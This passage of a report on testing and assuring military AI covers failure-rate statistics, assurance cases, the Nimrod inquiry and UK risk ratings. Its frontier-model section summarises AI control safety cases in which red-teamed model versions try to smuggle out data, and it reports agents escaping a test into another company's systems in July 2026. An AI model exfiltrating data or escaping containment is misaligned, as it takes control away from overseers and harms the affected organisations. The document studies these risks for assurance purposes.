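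This result depends on a deliberately pessimistic method, and it changes if the software might contain no faults. Salako and Zhao doubt that anyone can expect a self-driving car to be free of faults, because it relies on machine learning, and the same doubt applies to a vehicle finder. After several thousand clean results, a team may therefore learn more by checking its clips and its scoring than by adding another thousand clips.

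### Many conditions, many steps and an opponent

The operating domain may include 20 conditions, such as snow, dusk and dense towns, that differ enough to need separate claims. Each condition needs 299 clean trials, for a total of 5,980. If the team instead spread 299 trials over all 20, each would get about 15, and a clean record would support only the claim that the failure rate in any one condition is below 18%.

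But requiring zero failures in all 20 conditions would rule out nearly every good system. Software that fails once in 1,000 trials in every condition, ten times better than required, would complete all 5,980 trials without a failure only about one time in 400. The team has to either allow some failures or accept an average over the less dangerous conditions, and it should base that choice on the risk.

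Agents have a related problem, because small error rates compound over a chain of actions. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 50 independent steps without an error with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. To complete 95% of such tasks, it could make an error on at most about one step in 975.

The steps in a real task are not independent, because an agent may notice and fix an early mistake or build everything that follows on it. Testers can avoid assuming that steps are independent by counting whole tasks. Fifty-nine flawless tasks of 50 steps each, or 2,950 steps in total, support a claim that the agent completes at least 95% of tasks. Supporting the same claim by testing single steps would take nearly as many steps, and the result would still depend on the steps being independent.

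Random trials may miss a weakness that an opponent would deliberately exploit. Suppose one kind of netting always defeats the vehicle finder but appears in only one clip in 200. There is a 22% chance that 299 random clips include none of it, in which case the finder would have a clean record despite the weakness.

Random trials, however many, cannot put an upper limit on how often a system will fail when an opponent chooses its inputs. A red team, a group that tries to defeat the system as an opponent would, can look for inputs that make it fail. But if it finds none, the result applies only to opponents with similar skill and time.

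### The limit of testing

Some safety requirements are far stricter than 1 in 1,000. Civil airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

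In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing once. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate.

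Butler and Finelli also tried a shortcut called a reliability growth model, in which engineers repair each fault as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the line. Using data on six programs from an earlier experiment, they calculated that finding just the last fault that needed repair would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by a different argument. If software has a constant failure rate and nobody knows anything else about it, then after t hours without failure it has an even chance of running another t hours without failing.

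Test data from a command and control system show that reliability improves more slowly as repairs continue. After 40 failures, the total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testing first reveals the faults that cause failures most often, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the system less. A repair may also introduce a new fault, which is one reason to test again after a change.

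Most military AI doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because armed forces also need sophisticated technology to protect them from the enemy. But scale can make a moderate failure rate unacceptable. If 1,000 vehicles each decide 100 times a day whether an object is a person, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 errors a day.

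However, Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes feasible when a system rarely receives inputs in service and a computer can test it quickly. With one input a day in service and a tenth of a second for each test, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. A planning aid that a headquarters consults once a day is closer to this case than a flight-control computer is. But someone must still decide whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it.

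### Who marks the answers?

Developers of language models often use a second model, known as a judge, to mark the first model's answers. The judge is cheap enough to run on 10,000 answers, but it makes mistakes.

Feng and colleagues correct for these mistakes by having people mark a smaller set of answers and comparing their marks with the judge's. Suppose the limit is one wrong answer in 100, and the judge flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. The judge will then flag 0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.01, or 5.85%, of answers from a model exactly at the limit, and 5% of answers from a perfect model. The test has to distinguish these two rates, and the 5% is itself an estimate.

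In this example, their formula requires people to check more than 2,200 correct answers before even a flawless model has a 50% chance of passing. Having people mark 299 answers and apply the zero-failure rule would be easier. A judge is more useful when the limit is loose, as in one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, which allows a failure rate of 25%. For strict limits, the judge's false alarms must be much rarer than the failures it is meant to detect.

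The choice of judge introduces error that adding more questions does not remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a test in which three models judged 141 items from a safety benchmark. Differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the result, and their disagreements over particular items accounted for another 17%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

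In two applications, the usual standard errors, which measure the expected random error in a score, were 53 to 70% too small. Adding questions shrinks the margin of error but does not correct the shift in the score caused by the choice of judge, so the reported precision becomes more misleading. Messing estimates that three judges and three prompt wordings would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. This would not correct a mistake that all three judges shared, which only answers checked by people can reveal.

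Repeated answers to one question, like images from one flight, are not independent, so five of them provide less evidence than answers to five different questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, standard errors that allow for such repeats can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. When one model is tested twice, its scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats each question, with all its rewordings, as a single unit. It also recommends comparing two models on the same questions, which removes much of the noise caused by differences in question difficulty. An army can use that method to compare a new tool with its current one.

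The marks also need more detail than right or wrong. Missing a lorry and falsely boxing a trailer are both errors, but they have different consequences. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records that omit the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. A trial log should therefore record the type of error, the software version and the conditions.

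### Counting what people knew beforehand

Assessors usually know something about a system before testing it. The developers may have built similar systems, or added a simple safety device that engineers can check by ordinary methods. Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors count this evidence without inventing detailed beliefs.

In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a goal that the engineers were aiming for, ε, and a confidence θ that they have met it. The goal must be stricter than the required limit p. Many detailed beliefs fit those statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence after the test. When there are no failures, the worst case is that the system either just meets the goal, with probability θ, or sits just over the limit. The confidence after n clean trials is then

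θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 100 and the engineers aimed for 1 in 1,000. An assessor who is 90% sure that they succeeded needs 83 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the system meets the limit. One who is 50% sure needs 326, and one who is 10% sure needs 569. Zhao and colleagues consider the claim that self-driving cars cause no more fatal accidents than human drivers. The zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer needs 69 million, and one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

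The saving depends on good grounds for the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini warn that past success is weak evidence, because nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Even if ten earlier projects were comparable and all succeeded, an assessor who knew nothing else should put the next project's chance of success at only 11/12.

One failure can also eliminate the advantage. In the example with 83 trials, suppose the assessor assumes that every such system has a failure rate of at least 1 in 100,000. After one failure, the requirement rises to 764 trials, well above the 473 in the table. The worst case is now that a system that met its goal would almost never fail, so a failure is strong evidence that the system missed its goal.

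Test results from one place are weaker evidence of reliability in another. Zhao and colleagues imagine that the cars have completed 69 million clean miles in one city and are moving to a second. An assessor who is 99% confident that the cars will be at least as safe there needs about 19 million more clean miles, while one who is 80% confident needs about 170 million more. An army that tests on a home range and fights abroad is in the same position, and it will seldom have grounds for 99% confidence.

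### Making better use of each trial

In a sequential test, the team checks the results so far after every trial and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War. Suppose a good system fails once in 1,000 trials and a bad one once in 100, and the team accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a good system and a 5% chance of passing a bad one. Under Wald's rule, a system with no failures passes after 326 trials, and each failure adds about 255 trials to that requirement. The team rejects a system that fails twice in the first 185 trials.

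On average, the rule takes about 400 trials for the good system and 250 for the bad one. A fixed plan with similar protection takes 628. The rule assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that trials are independent, so it is unreliable if the team runs the easy trials first or changes the software halfway through.

Designed experiments help testers find which conditions cause problems. Suppose light, season, height, camera, haze and netting might each affect the vehicle finder, and each has two settings, making 64 combinations. A designed experiment can use 16 of them, balanced so that every run helps estimate the effect of all six conditions.

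The drawback is that the team cannot fully separate the effects of different pairs of conditions. If the software struggles only when dusk and netting coincide, the team may learn from 16 runs that some pair is responsible, but not which one. These experiments work better with a graded measure, such as the distance at which the software first finds a lorry, because misses are too rare to compare across so few runs.

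Testers use combinatorial coverage to check whether their tests include every combination of a few settings. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 full combinations, but six well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of settings. This is efficient if a fault appears every time two particular conditions coincide, as is often the case in ordinary software. But an image model may fail on only one in 20 clips that combine dusk and netting, and a single test clip will usually miss the problem. Six tests without a failure, on their own, support only the claim that the failure rate is below 39%. Coverage is therefore a good way to find gaps in a test plan, but the team still needs repeated trials to estimate a failure rate.

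### Simulation checked against live trials

Simulation can supply trials that would be too rare, expensive or dangerous to run in the real world. The National Academies committee urged the US Air Force to invest in artificial training data, digital copies of its equipment, and exercises that combine real forces with simulated ones. The car industry shows the possible scale. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020, Waymo's self-driving cars had covered more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation.

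The live trials still limit what those simulated miles can prove. Every real failure either also occurs in simulation or is a case where the two disagree, so the real failure rate can be no higher than the simulated rate plus the rate of disagreement. To show that disagreements occur in fewer than 1 case in 100, a team needs 299 matched pairs of live and simulated trials with no disagreement. Without other evidence that the simulator is accurate, even a million simulated runs with no failures can then show only that the real failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

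The team has to compare each live trial with its matching simulation. If the vehicle finder misses eight lorries in 100 live trials and a different eight in the matching simulations, the simulator has not reproduced what makes a lorry hard to find, even though the totals agree.

Simulation can also concentrate on rare but dangerous events. Suppose a drone boat meets a crossing vessel at night on one mission in 1,000, and its software can cause a collision only then. Showing fewer than one collision in 10,000 missions would take 29,956 ordinary missions without a collision. The team could instead simulate only the night encounters. There, 29 runs without a collision would support a rate below 1 in 10 encounters, and therefore below 1 in 10,000 missions overall.

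That saving requires an accurate simulator, a correct figure for how often the encounter happens, and no collisions from any other cause. Salako and Muhammad note that methods of this kind typically need validated simulation models. An opponent can make the encounter figure wrong just by sending more vessels out at night.

### Asking less of the software

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that it doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidance under which assessors never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms have to provide any further reliability the system needs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level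 but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

On a drone boat, the separate mechanism could be a simple run-time monitor that stops the boat when radar shows another vessel too close. Suppose the autonomy software steers into danger in fewer than 1 encounter in 100, and the monitor fails to act fewer than 1 time in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen in fewer than 1 encounter in 100,000. Testing the parts separately takes 299 failure-free trials of the software and 2,995 of the monitor, or 3,294 in total, and gives at least 90% confidence that both claims are true. Testing the whole boat would take 299,572 failure-free trials to show the same combined rate at 95% confidence.

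The saving depends on the failures being unrelated, but heavy rain can blind a camera and clutter a radar at the same time. Littlewood and Strigini note that separately written programs also tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. To avoid assuming independence, the team would have to test the monitor in situations where the autonomy software actually fails. It would need 2,995 such situations. If the software fails in 1 of every 100 encounters, finding that many would take about 300,000 encounters, unless the team can create the failures deliberately.

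## How does test evidence become a case for fielding a system?

Tests can show how often a drone boat's autonomy software and its monitor each fail, but they cannot easily show that the failures are unrelated. Someone has to give reasons for believing that they are, and others need a chance to challenge those reasons. Engineers set out the reasons in an assurance case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case.

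### The parts of a case

A case for fielding a system starts with a top claim, such as "this software is acceptable for brigade analysts to use". Its writers give the claim's context by describing the system, its operating domain and how people will use it. Then they split the claim into sub-claims, and keep splitting until evidence such as a test report can directly support each one. They also list the assumptions they have not proved.

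Many industries draw this structure in Goal Structuring Notation, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses throughout. Claims appear as "goals", with lines running down to the claims and evidence that support them. Context, assumptions and justifications sit at the side. One symbol marks a claim that still needs support, and another marks a link that needs its own argument, for example that the test data are good enough to rely on. Readers can see at a glance which claims lack support.

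A complete case also lists the doubts that would undermine each claim if they turned out to be true. Assurance researchers call these defeaters.

### A case for the vehicle finder

Suppose the army wants to issue the vehicle finder to a brigade's analysts next month. Analysts working alone miss 20 lorries in 100, so the army requires the software to miss no more than 15 in 100. The top claim is that the software helps analysts find lorries in daylight footage of farmland, in clear weather or fog, without creating unacceptable risk. The team supports this claim with five sub-claims.

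| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit of 15 misses in 100 is strict enough | Analysts alone missed 20 in 100 on the same footage | Those analysts were unusually tired | Stands: rested analysts missed 18 |
| The software meets the limit in clear weather | 24 misses on 300 flights, one lorry per flight | The software had learned from some of these flights | Stands: flight records show no overlap |
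| It meets the limit in fog | 30 misses on 300 foggy flights | Light fog may be hiding a problem in dense fog | Fails |
| It works as well on the brigade's laptops | 25 misses when the team reran the 300 clear flights on a laptop | The laptop version stores its numbers less precisely | Stands |
| A road without boxes has no lorries on it | Few misses in the trials above | An opponent can cover his lorries | Fails: netting hid 27 lorries out of 30 |

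Taken together, the 300 flights support the fog claim. Their 30 misses indicate, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below about 13 in 100, which is within the limit. When a reviewer asks about dense fog, the team separates the 60 flights with visibility below two kilometres and finds that they had 18 of the misses, a rate of 30 in 100. Software exactly at the limit would do that badly in only about one in 400 such trials, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The other 240 flights had 12 misses, which supports a rate below about 8 in 100.

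The army therefore forbids use of the software when visibility is below three kilometres. This limit includes an extra kilometre because the brigade measures visibility at the launch site, and the fog may be thicker over the road. The team adds the limit to the top claim, and on foggy mornings the analysts watch raw video as they do now.

The last claim fails in all weather, so setting a minimum visibility for using the software would not fix it. The restriction therefore applies to what analysts may conclude. They can report a lorry that the software has found and they have checked, but they can't report that a road is empty just because the software marked nothing on it.

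With these two restrictions, the risk owner can approve the software next month, and the army can use it on clear days without waiting for a version that works in dense fog. If the army had relied on the average for fog, it would have fielded the software in dense fog too soon.

### AMLAS: the learned component

The example takes the requirement and the test footage as given, but producing them is most of the difficult work. The University of York's AMLAS method covers that work for components that learn from labelled examples. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides it into six stages. At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern, a diagram with blanks for the details of the system. Paterson and colleagues work through the stages for a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs.

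1. **Scope.** The team starts from the dangers of the whole car and works out what the detector has to do. It must find a stop sign in 95% of video frames once the car is within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
2. **Requirements.** The team translates these into something developers can calculate. In the example this is a mean average precision, a combined score for finding, labelling and locating objects, of at least 0.90. The score has to hold across listed levels of rain, fog, glare and darkness, and for damaged or partly hidden signs.
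3. **Data.** The pictures must be relevant, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between types of sign. These ones come from Germany, so the team removes signs that British roads don't have. Too few show heavy rain, so it adds artificial ones.
4. **Learning.** Developers record why they chose the type of model and its settings, and test candidates on data set aside for the purpose.
5. **Verification.** Other people test the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen, with extra weight on hard but realistic cases. In an illustrative result, the score drops below 0.90 once fog passes 0.5 on an artificial scale. The team then has to show that real fog on the car's routes stays below that level.
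6. **Deployment.** The team repeats the tests on the car's own computer, where a compressed version of the model may be less accurate, and plans how to monitor the model in use.

The second stage carries much of the risk, because a convenient score can leave out part of the original safety requirement. For example, if testers pool the frames from all signs, a detector can score 95% by detecting 19 of 20 signs in every frame where they appear and never detecting the twentieth, which the car would then drive past. Paterson and colleagues require the team to justify the translation, but they list the choice of precise measures as an open question.

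Labels can also distort the result. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of majority vote. Part of the vehicle finder's measured miss rate may likewise come from disagreement among the people who marked the lorries.

Mathematical proof is of limited help. Engineers can sometimes prove that a network's answer for one picture will stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such a proof is little evidence of how well the network will work in rain.

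AMLAS informed Dstl's guide to assurance, and teams have applied it to a wildfire alert system and a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) applies it to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process generates. These projects show that engineers can follow the method, but they are weaker evidence that it leads to safer products, since showing that would require a comparison with teams that worked differently.

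AMLAS focuses on components such as image classifiers, and Paterson and colleagues say that large language models are not its main concern. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and reward. An army buying a planning assistant built on a language model would have to adapt the method much further.

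### SACE: the whole system in its surroundings

A drone with a perfect lorry detector can still fly into a power line. York has a companion method, SACE, for systems that make their own decisions. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) revised it in July in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. SACE's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument first splits into two branches, one for operation inside the operating domain and one for operation outside it.

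The process has eight stages. The team defines the operating domain and the scenarios that may arise in it, then looks for dangerous combinations of scenario, surroundings and decision. Next it writes a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must behave to avoid or control those dangers. The next three stages turn the concept into requirements, check the design against them, and look for new failures the design has introduced. The seventh stage covers operation outside the domain, and the eighth covers verification.

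The domain's level of detail matters from the start. An office robot's domain may include walls and doors, but some sensors cannot detect a glass door, so the team has to specify materials as well. But too much detail creates more combinations than anyone can analyse.

The seventh stage is the most useful for a weapon or vehicle that an opponent is trying to disrupt. The system first has to recognise that it is leaving its domain, which is hard because sensors are slow, noisy and often measure the wrong thing. SACE therefore recommends margins, so a drone that can safely fly in winds of 15 km/h, with gusts of 20, might use a single limit of 12. The system must also avoid switching rapidly in and out of autonomous operation at the boundary.

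Then the team defines a minimum-risk strategy for what the system does outside its operating limits. Returning within them is often best, as when a robot submarine that has sunk too deep can rise. A drone that a storm has blown out to sea and out of contact with its base cannot use its normal emergency landing. Handing control to a person is another option, but Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steady a car's steering after taking over.

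SACE applies only after someone has decided what "sufficiently safe" means, and it ends before the system enters service. It also covers only one autonomous system at a time, so a navy that wants boats to manoeuvre as a swarm needs a further argument about how the boats affect each other.

### Assurance 2.0: doubts inside the case

The column of doubts in the vehicle finder's table follows a method that the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set out in *Assurance 2.0*. They accept that assurance cases had served traditional safety-critical systems well, but they had seen cases "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning. In their method, writers keep the structure of claims and evidence, and also search for doubts, called defeaters, and record them in the case.

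The method also examines each step of reasoning. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a case in this style as having arguments that connect evidence to claims, and side claims that justify those connections. For example, the 24 misses on 300 flights support a claim about the brigade's work only if the brigade will fly over similar terrain, which is the side claim here. A defeater can attack the claim, the evidence or the step between them. Templates called theories let a team reuse a well-tested piece of argument for the next system.

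When the case is written in such a strict form, software can check its logic, for instance by looking for contradictory claims, but it cannot check whether test results were reported honestly or whether anyone has thought of netting.

The countercase, an assurance case for the opposite claim, is a more aggressive version of the same idea. A second team might argue that the vehicle finder will make the brigade miss more lorries than before, because analysts will stop looking at footage without boxes. If the second team can make a good argument for this, the first team has more work to do.

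*Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) describes the reasoning behind this as eliminative induction, in which confidence grows as people remove sources of doubt. Some researchers express that confidence as a count, such as four doubts removed out of five. A team can easily manipulate the count by listing only two weak doubts and removing both to report a perfect score. A risk owner also learns more from the doubts that remain than from the count. Bloomfield and Rushby have since argued that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case.

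### The American framework of April 2025

York's methods concern safety. Kapusta and colleagues wanted one case that would also cover performance, security, law and ethics, so their top claim is that the system will do what its owners intend as well as avoid unacceptable risk. They divide the work into three phases.

In the first, a programme prepares by opening an assurance plan, describing the military need, and documenting the system, its users and its foreseeable misuse. It also records what is specific to the AI, such as the model, the data and the division of work between people and software. It then splits the top claim into sub-claims, and decides what evidence each will need and who will accept the case. It finishes the plan with a schedule of work and rules for the period after fielding. For the vehicle finder, the army would set the limit of 15 misses in 100 at this point, before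 anyone had seen results that might tempt them to change it.

The second phase establishes assurance in a loop. The programme plans an assessment, carries it out, analyses the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked. Reviewers then examine the case, and the loop repeats until the designated stakeholders accept the top-level case. Early rounds may be rough experiments to find hazards, while later ones should resemble real operations.

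In the third phase, the programme maintains assurance by monitoring the system, collecting reports from operators, controlling versions and handling incidents. It reassesses the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when an unexpected risk may have appeared. If the drones get a new camera, for example, the owners of the vehicle finder's case have to reopen it. The section after next discusses reopening a case.

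The argument for faster fielding depends on reviewers sharing evidence. Separate offices now review safety, cybersecurity and ethics, and each can ask developers to rerun tests or write another version of the same report. Separate reviews can also miss dangers. Kapusta and colleagues imagine a security team that looks only for familiar software flaws and a safety board that checks only a robot's mechanics. Both approve the robot, and neither notices that an altered image could make it move dangerously.

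This is a good reason to expect less duplication, but the framework includes no measurements of time saved. It also doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, test methods or a division of responsibilities, and Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can apply it. A further weakness is that it defines a system as assured once the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case, even if they are confident for bad reasons.

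### Frontier models

All of these methods begin with a defined use. But a frontier model may do anything from drafting a supply plan to writing software, and nobody can list everything its users will ask. Developers who write safety cases for such models therefore tend to claim that the model will not cause a particular kind of severe harm, whatever people ask of it. Researchers have sketched three ways to argue this.

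The simplest safety argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to cyberattacks, using tests on tasks that stand in for parts of a real attack. The argument fails if the testers did not bring out the model's full ability, or if someone later gives the model better tools. It also soon goes out of date when models improve every few months.

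Once a model is capable enough to do harm, the case for fielding it can rest on safeguards. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) have a red team measure how much effort it takes to get past a model's protections, then estimate how far that effort would deter real attackers. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) consider a model that might try to smuggle out secret data. Their red team builds versions of the model that try to do so and tests whether the controls stop them. This case depends on the red team being at least as good at smuggling out data as the model, and on the controls working as well in service as in the test. An escape like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, would defeat a claim of containment.

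The third argument is that the model behaves well even where nothing restrains it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a model by having it debate a copy of itself. The safety case depends on four claims: the model has become good at debate, good debating implies that it is mostly honest, it will stay honest in service, and the setting can tolerate some mistakes. The second claim still needs research, and the fourth rules out any use in which one lie could be fatal.

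All four works describe hypothetical systems or templates, so they show what a case would need but not that any model has met those requirements. Their scope also makes them less useful to an army, because a supplier might prove that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon, yet the model could still misjudge the load limit of a bridge. The army needs its own case for each military use, with an operating domain and a miss rate, and can use the supplier's case as evidence for one branch of its argument.

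### When the case is only paper

British defence has relied on safety cases for decades. AMLAS and SACE both take their definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-056, the UK Ministry of Defence's standard for safety management. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe in one stated use and setting. Under the 2007 issue, contractors must identify hazards, keep a log of them and reduce the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Riskier and more complex systems need more and better evidence. Contractors must also look for counter-evidence, meaning facts that could undermine the argument. The standard sets these goals but largely leaves the choice of methods to the contractor.

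A year before that issue, on 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems and the ministry's project team had drawn up between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident, and that BAE Systems and the project team had wasted it.

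BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards in the Nimrod's safety case "open" and about 30% "unclassified". These included the fire hazard that the inquiry linked to the loss of the aircraft. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years, so the safety case became a paper exercise to document what they already believed.

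People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is, a fault that critics call confirmation bias. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists it among four published criticisms of assurance cases. The others are that writers get too little guidance on building a sound argument, that the method depends on a strong regulatory culture, and that it handles uncertainty badly. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) warns that cases become "self-righteous" when developers assess themselves.

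Independent challenge is the usual reply, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the Nimrod's independent adviser, had failed to do the job properly. Reviewers therefore need time, access to the evidence and the standing to refuse, as well as formal independence. That standing depends on who employs them, which is discussed in the section on Britain and other states.

Defeaters counter the bias more directly, because they make finding faults part of the writers' task. They would have added little in the Nimrod's case, where the writers had already listed the fire hazard. It had no adequate answer, and the work went ahead anyway. A case needs a rule that an unanswered doubt about a severe harm blocks approval unless the risk owner accepts it by name and in writing.

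There is little evidence that any of these remedies works, and most of it is expert judgement and worked examples. The neighbouring field of computer security has no better evidence. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) found a notable lack of quality checks for security assurance cases in the literature it reviewed. An army could test the remedies cheaply. It could take a sound case, plant ten known faults in copies of it, such as training footage reused in a test or a hazard closed without evidence, and give the copies to different review teams, only some of which had to list defeaters. If those teams found eight of the faults and the others found four, the army would have a reason to require defeaters, and an estimate of how many faults its reviews still miss.

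## How should the depth of checking and the date of fielding follow from the risk?

Proportionate assurance means putting the most effort where failure would do the most harm, and accepting less evidence where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to correct. Reviewers who spend a week hunting for planted faults in one assurance case can't spend that week on another. An army that checked a personnel chatbot as thoroughly as a missile would run out of testers and field both late.

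### Ratings and approvers

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive requires an overall ethical risk rating for each use of AI, where "ethical" covers physical and psychological harm as well as discrimination. The rating combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is, and determines who has to approve the use.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
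| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committees that approve requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The main budget-holding organisation concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

Because the risk rating applies to a particular use, the same language model could be rated minor for summarising leave requests and severe for drafting target lists. A small project's rating may require it to go to ministers even when its budget alone would not. For AI components rated major or above, the directive also recommends that teams record why AI offers a better balance of risk than existing technology.

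Ministry policy calls for special attention to AI used in kinetic effects, meaning the use of physical force, and to AI in novel or contentious applications. Teams must refer these uses to the ministry's AI policy unit when the risk needs an owner at the top of the department. Outsiders can't easily tell which cases qualify, because the method for identifying them belongs in the directive's second part, which was not available to the public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936*, a page in training materials made with Dstl.

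The level of approval depends on residual risk, so the rating is right only if the controls work as intended. A team that overestimates its controls also lowers the rank of the person who reviews them. Suppose a team rates the vehicle finder moderate because an analyst checks every box it draws. If analysts at the end of a night shift approve boxes without looking, the real risk may be major, and no defence-wide body will have reviewed the case.

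CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a civil framework that would reduce this problem. It separates intrinsic risks, which exist whoever or whatever does the task, from design risks, such as the level of autonomy. Any task that could cause irreversible harm counts as high-risk by default. An army could borrow the idea by basing the amount of testing on the harm that would follow if the controls failed, and using residual risk only to decide who approves the system.

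### How much confidence, and compared with what?

Developers must define performance targets for the system's operating context and demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure. JSP 936 deliberately gives no scale for this, so each team has to choose its own numbers. Cockburn and Farrow's June 2026 report identified eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive, including adequacy of evidence, according to PulseAugur's summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

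A team can respond to higher risk by raising its confidence or by tightening its limit, and the two require very different amounts of testing. Under the zero-failure rule, raising confidence from 80% to 99% cuts the chance of passing a system exactly at the limit from 20% to 1%, and takes less than three times as many clean trials. Making the limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many. Because extra confidence requires relatively few additional trials, a team with a high-risk system has little excuse for settling for 80%.

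The limit can come from the method the AI replaces. Where existing performance targets are acceptable, the directive says it "may be appropriate" to show that the new system is "globally at least equivalent", meaning that it does at least as well overall. AI Knowledge Tree's *Measuring Reliability* is firmer, requiring AI to be at least as reliable as the people or systems it replaces, and it adds that combat may demand a much higher standard than training.

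An overall comparison can hide poor performance in one condition, as the vehicle finder's average did with fog. It can also mislead when software examines far more video than the analysts did, so the team should compare harm per month as well as errors per decision.

"At least equivalent" also needs a margin, because no trial can show that two miss rates are exactly equal. Suppose analysts and software both miss 20 lorries in 100, and the army will accept software that is up to five percentage points worse. If it tests the two methods on different lorries, it needs about 790 lorries for each method to have a four-in-five chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the software is within that margin. With a margin of ten points, it needs about 200 for each. Choosing the margin means deciding how much harm is acceptable, and the risk owner should do this before the trial.

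*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that asking whether a system is reliable makes sense only if the use and the user are specified. That argument can justify a looser standard as well as a stricter one. The directive says that some systems can tolerate wrong individual outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable, and that ignoring this may waste the potential gains of AI.

### Why the rating has to rise

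A risk rating can become too low even if nobody changes the software. Suppose the vehicle finder draws 1,000 boxes a day, 1 in 100 is false, and analysts catch 19 of every 20 false ones. One false box then gets past them every two days. If the army lets an agent send a second drone to every box without waiting for an analyst, the agent acts on ten false boxes a day. If ten brigades use the agent this way, the total rises to 100 a day, which is 200 times the original figure, even though the vehicle finder's error rate is the same.

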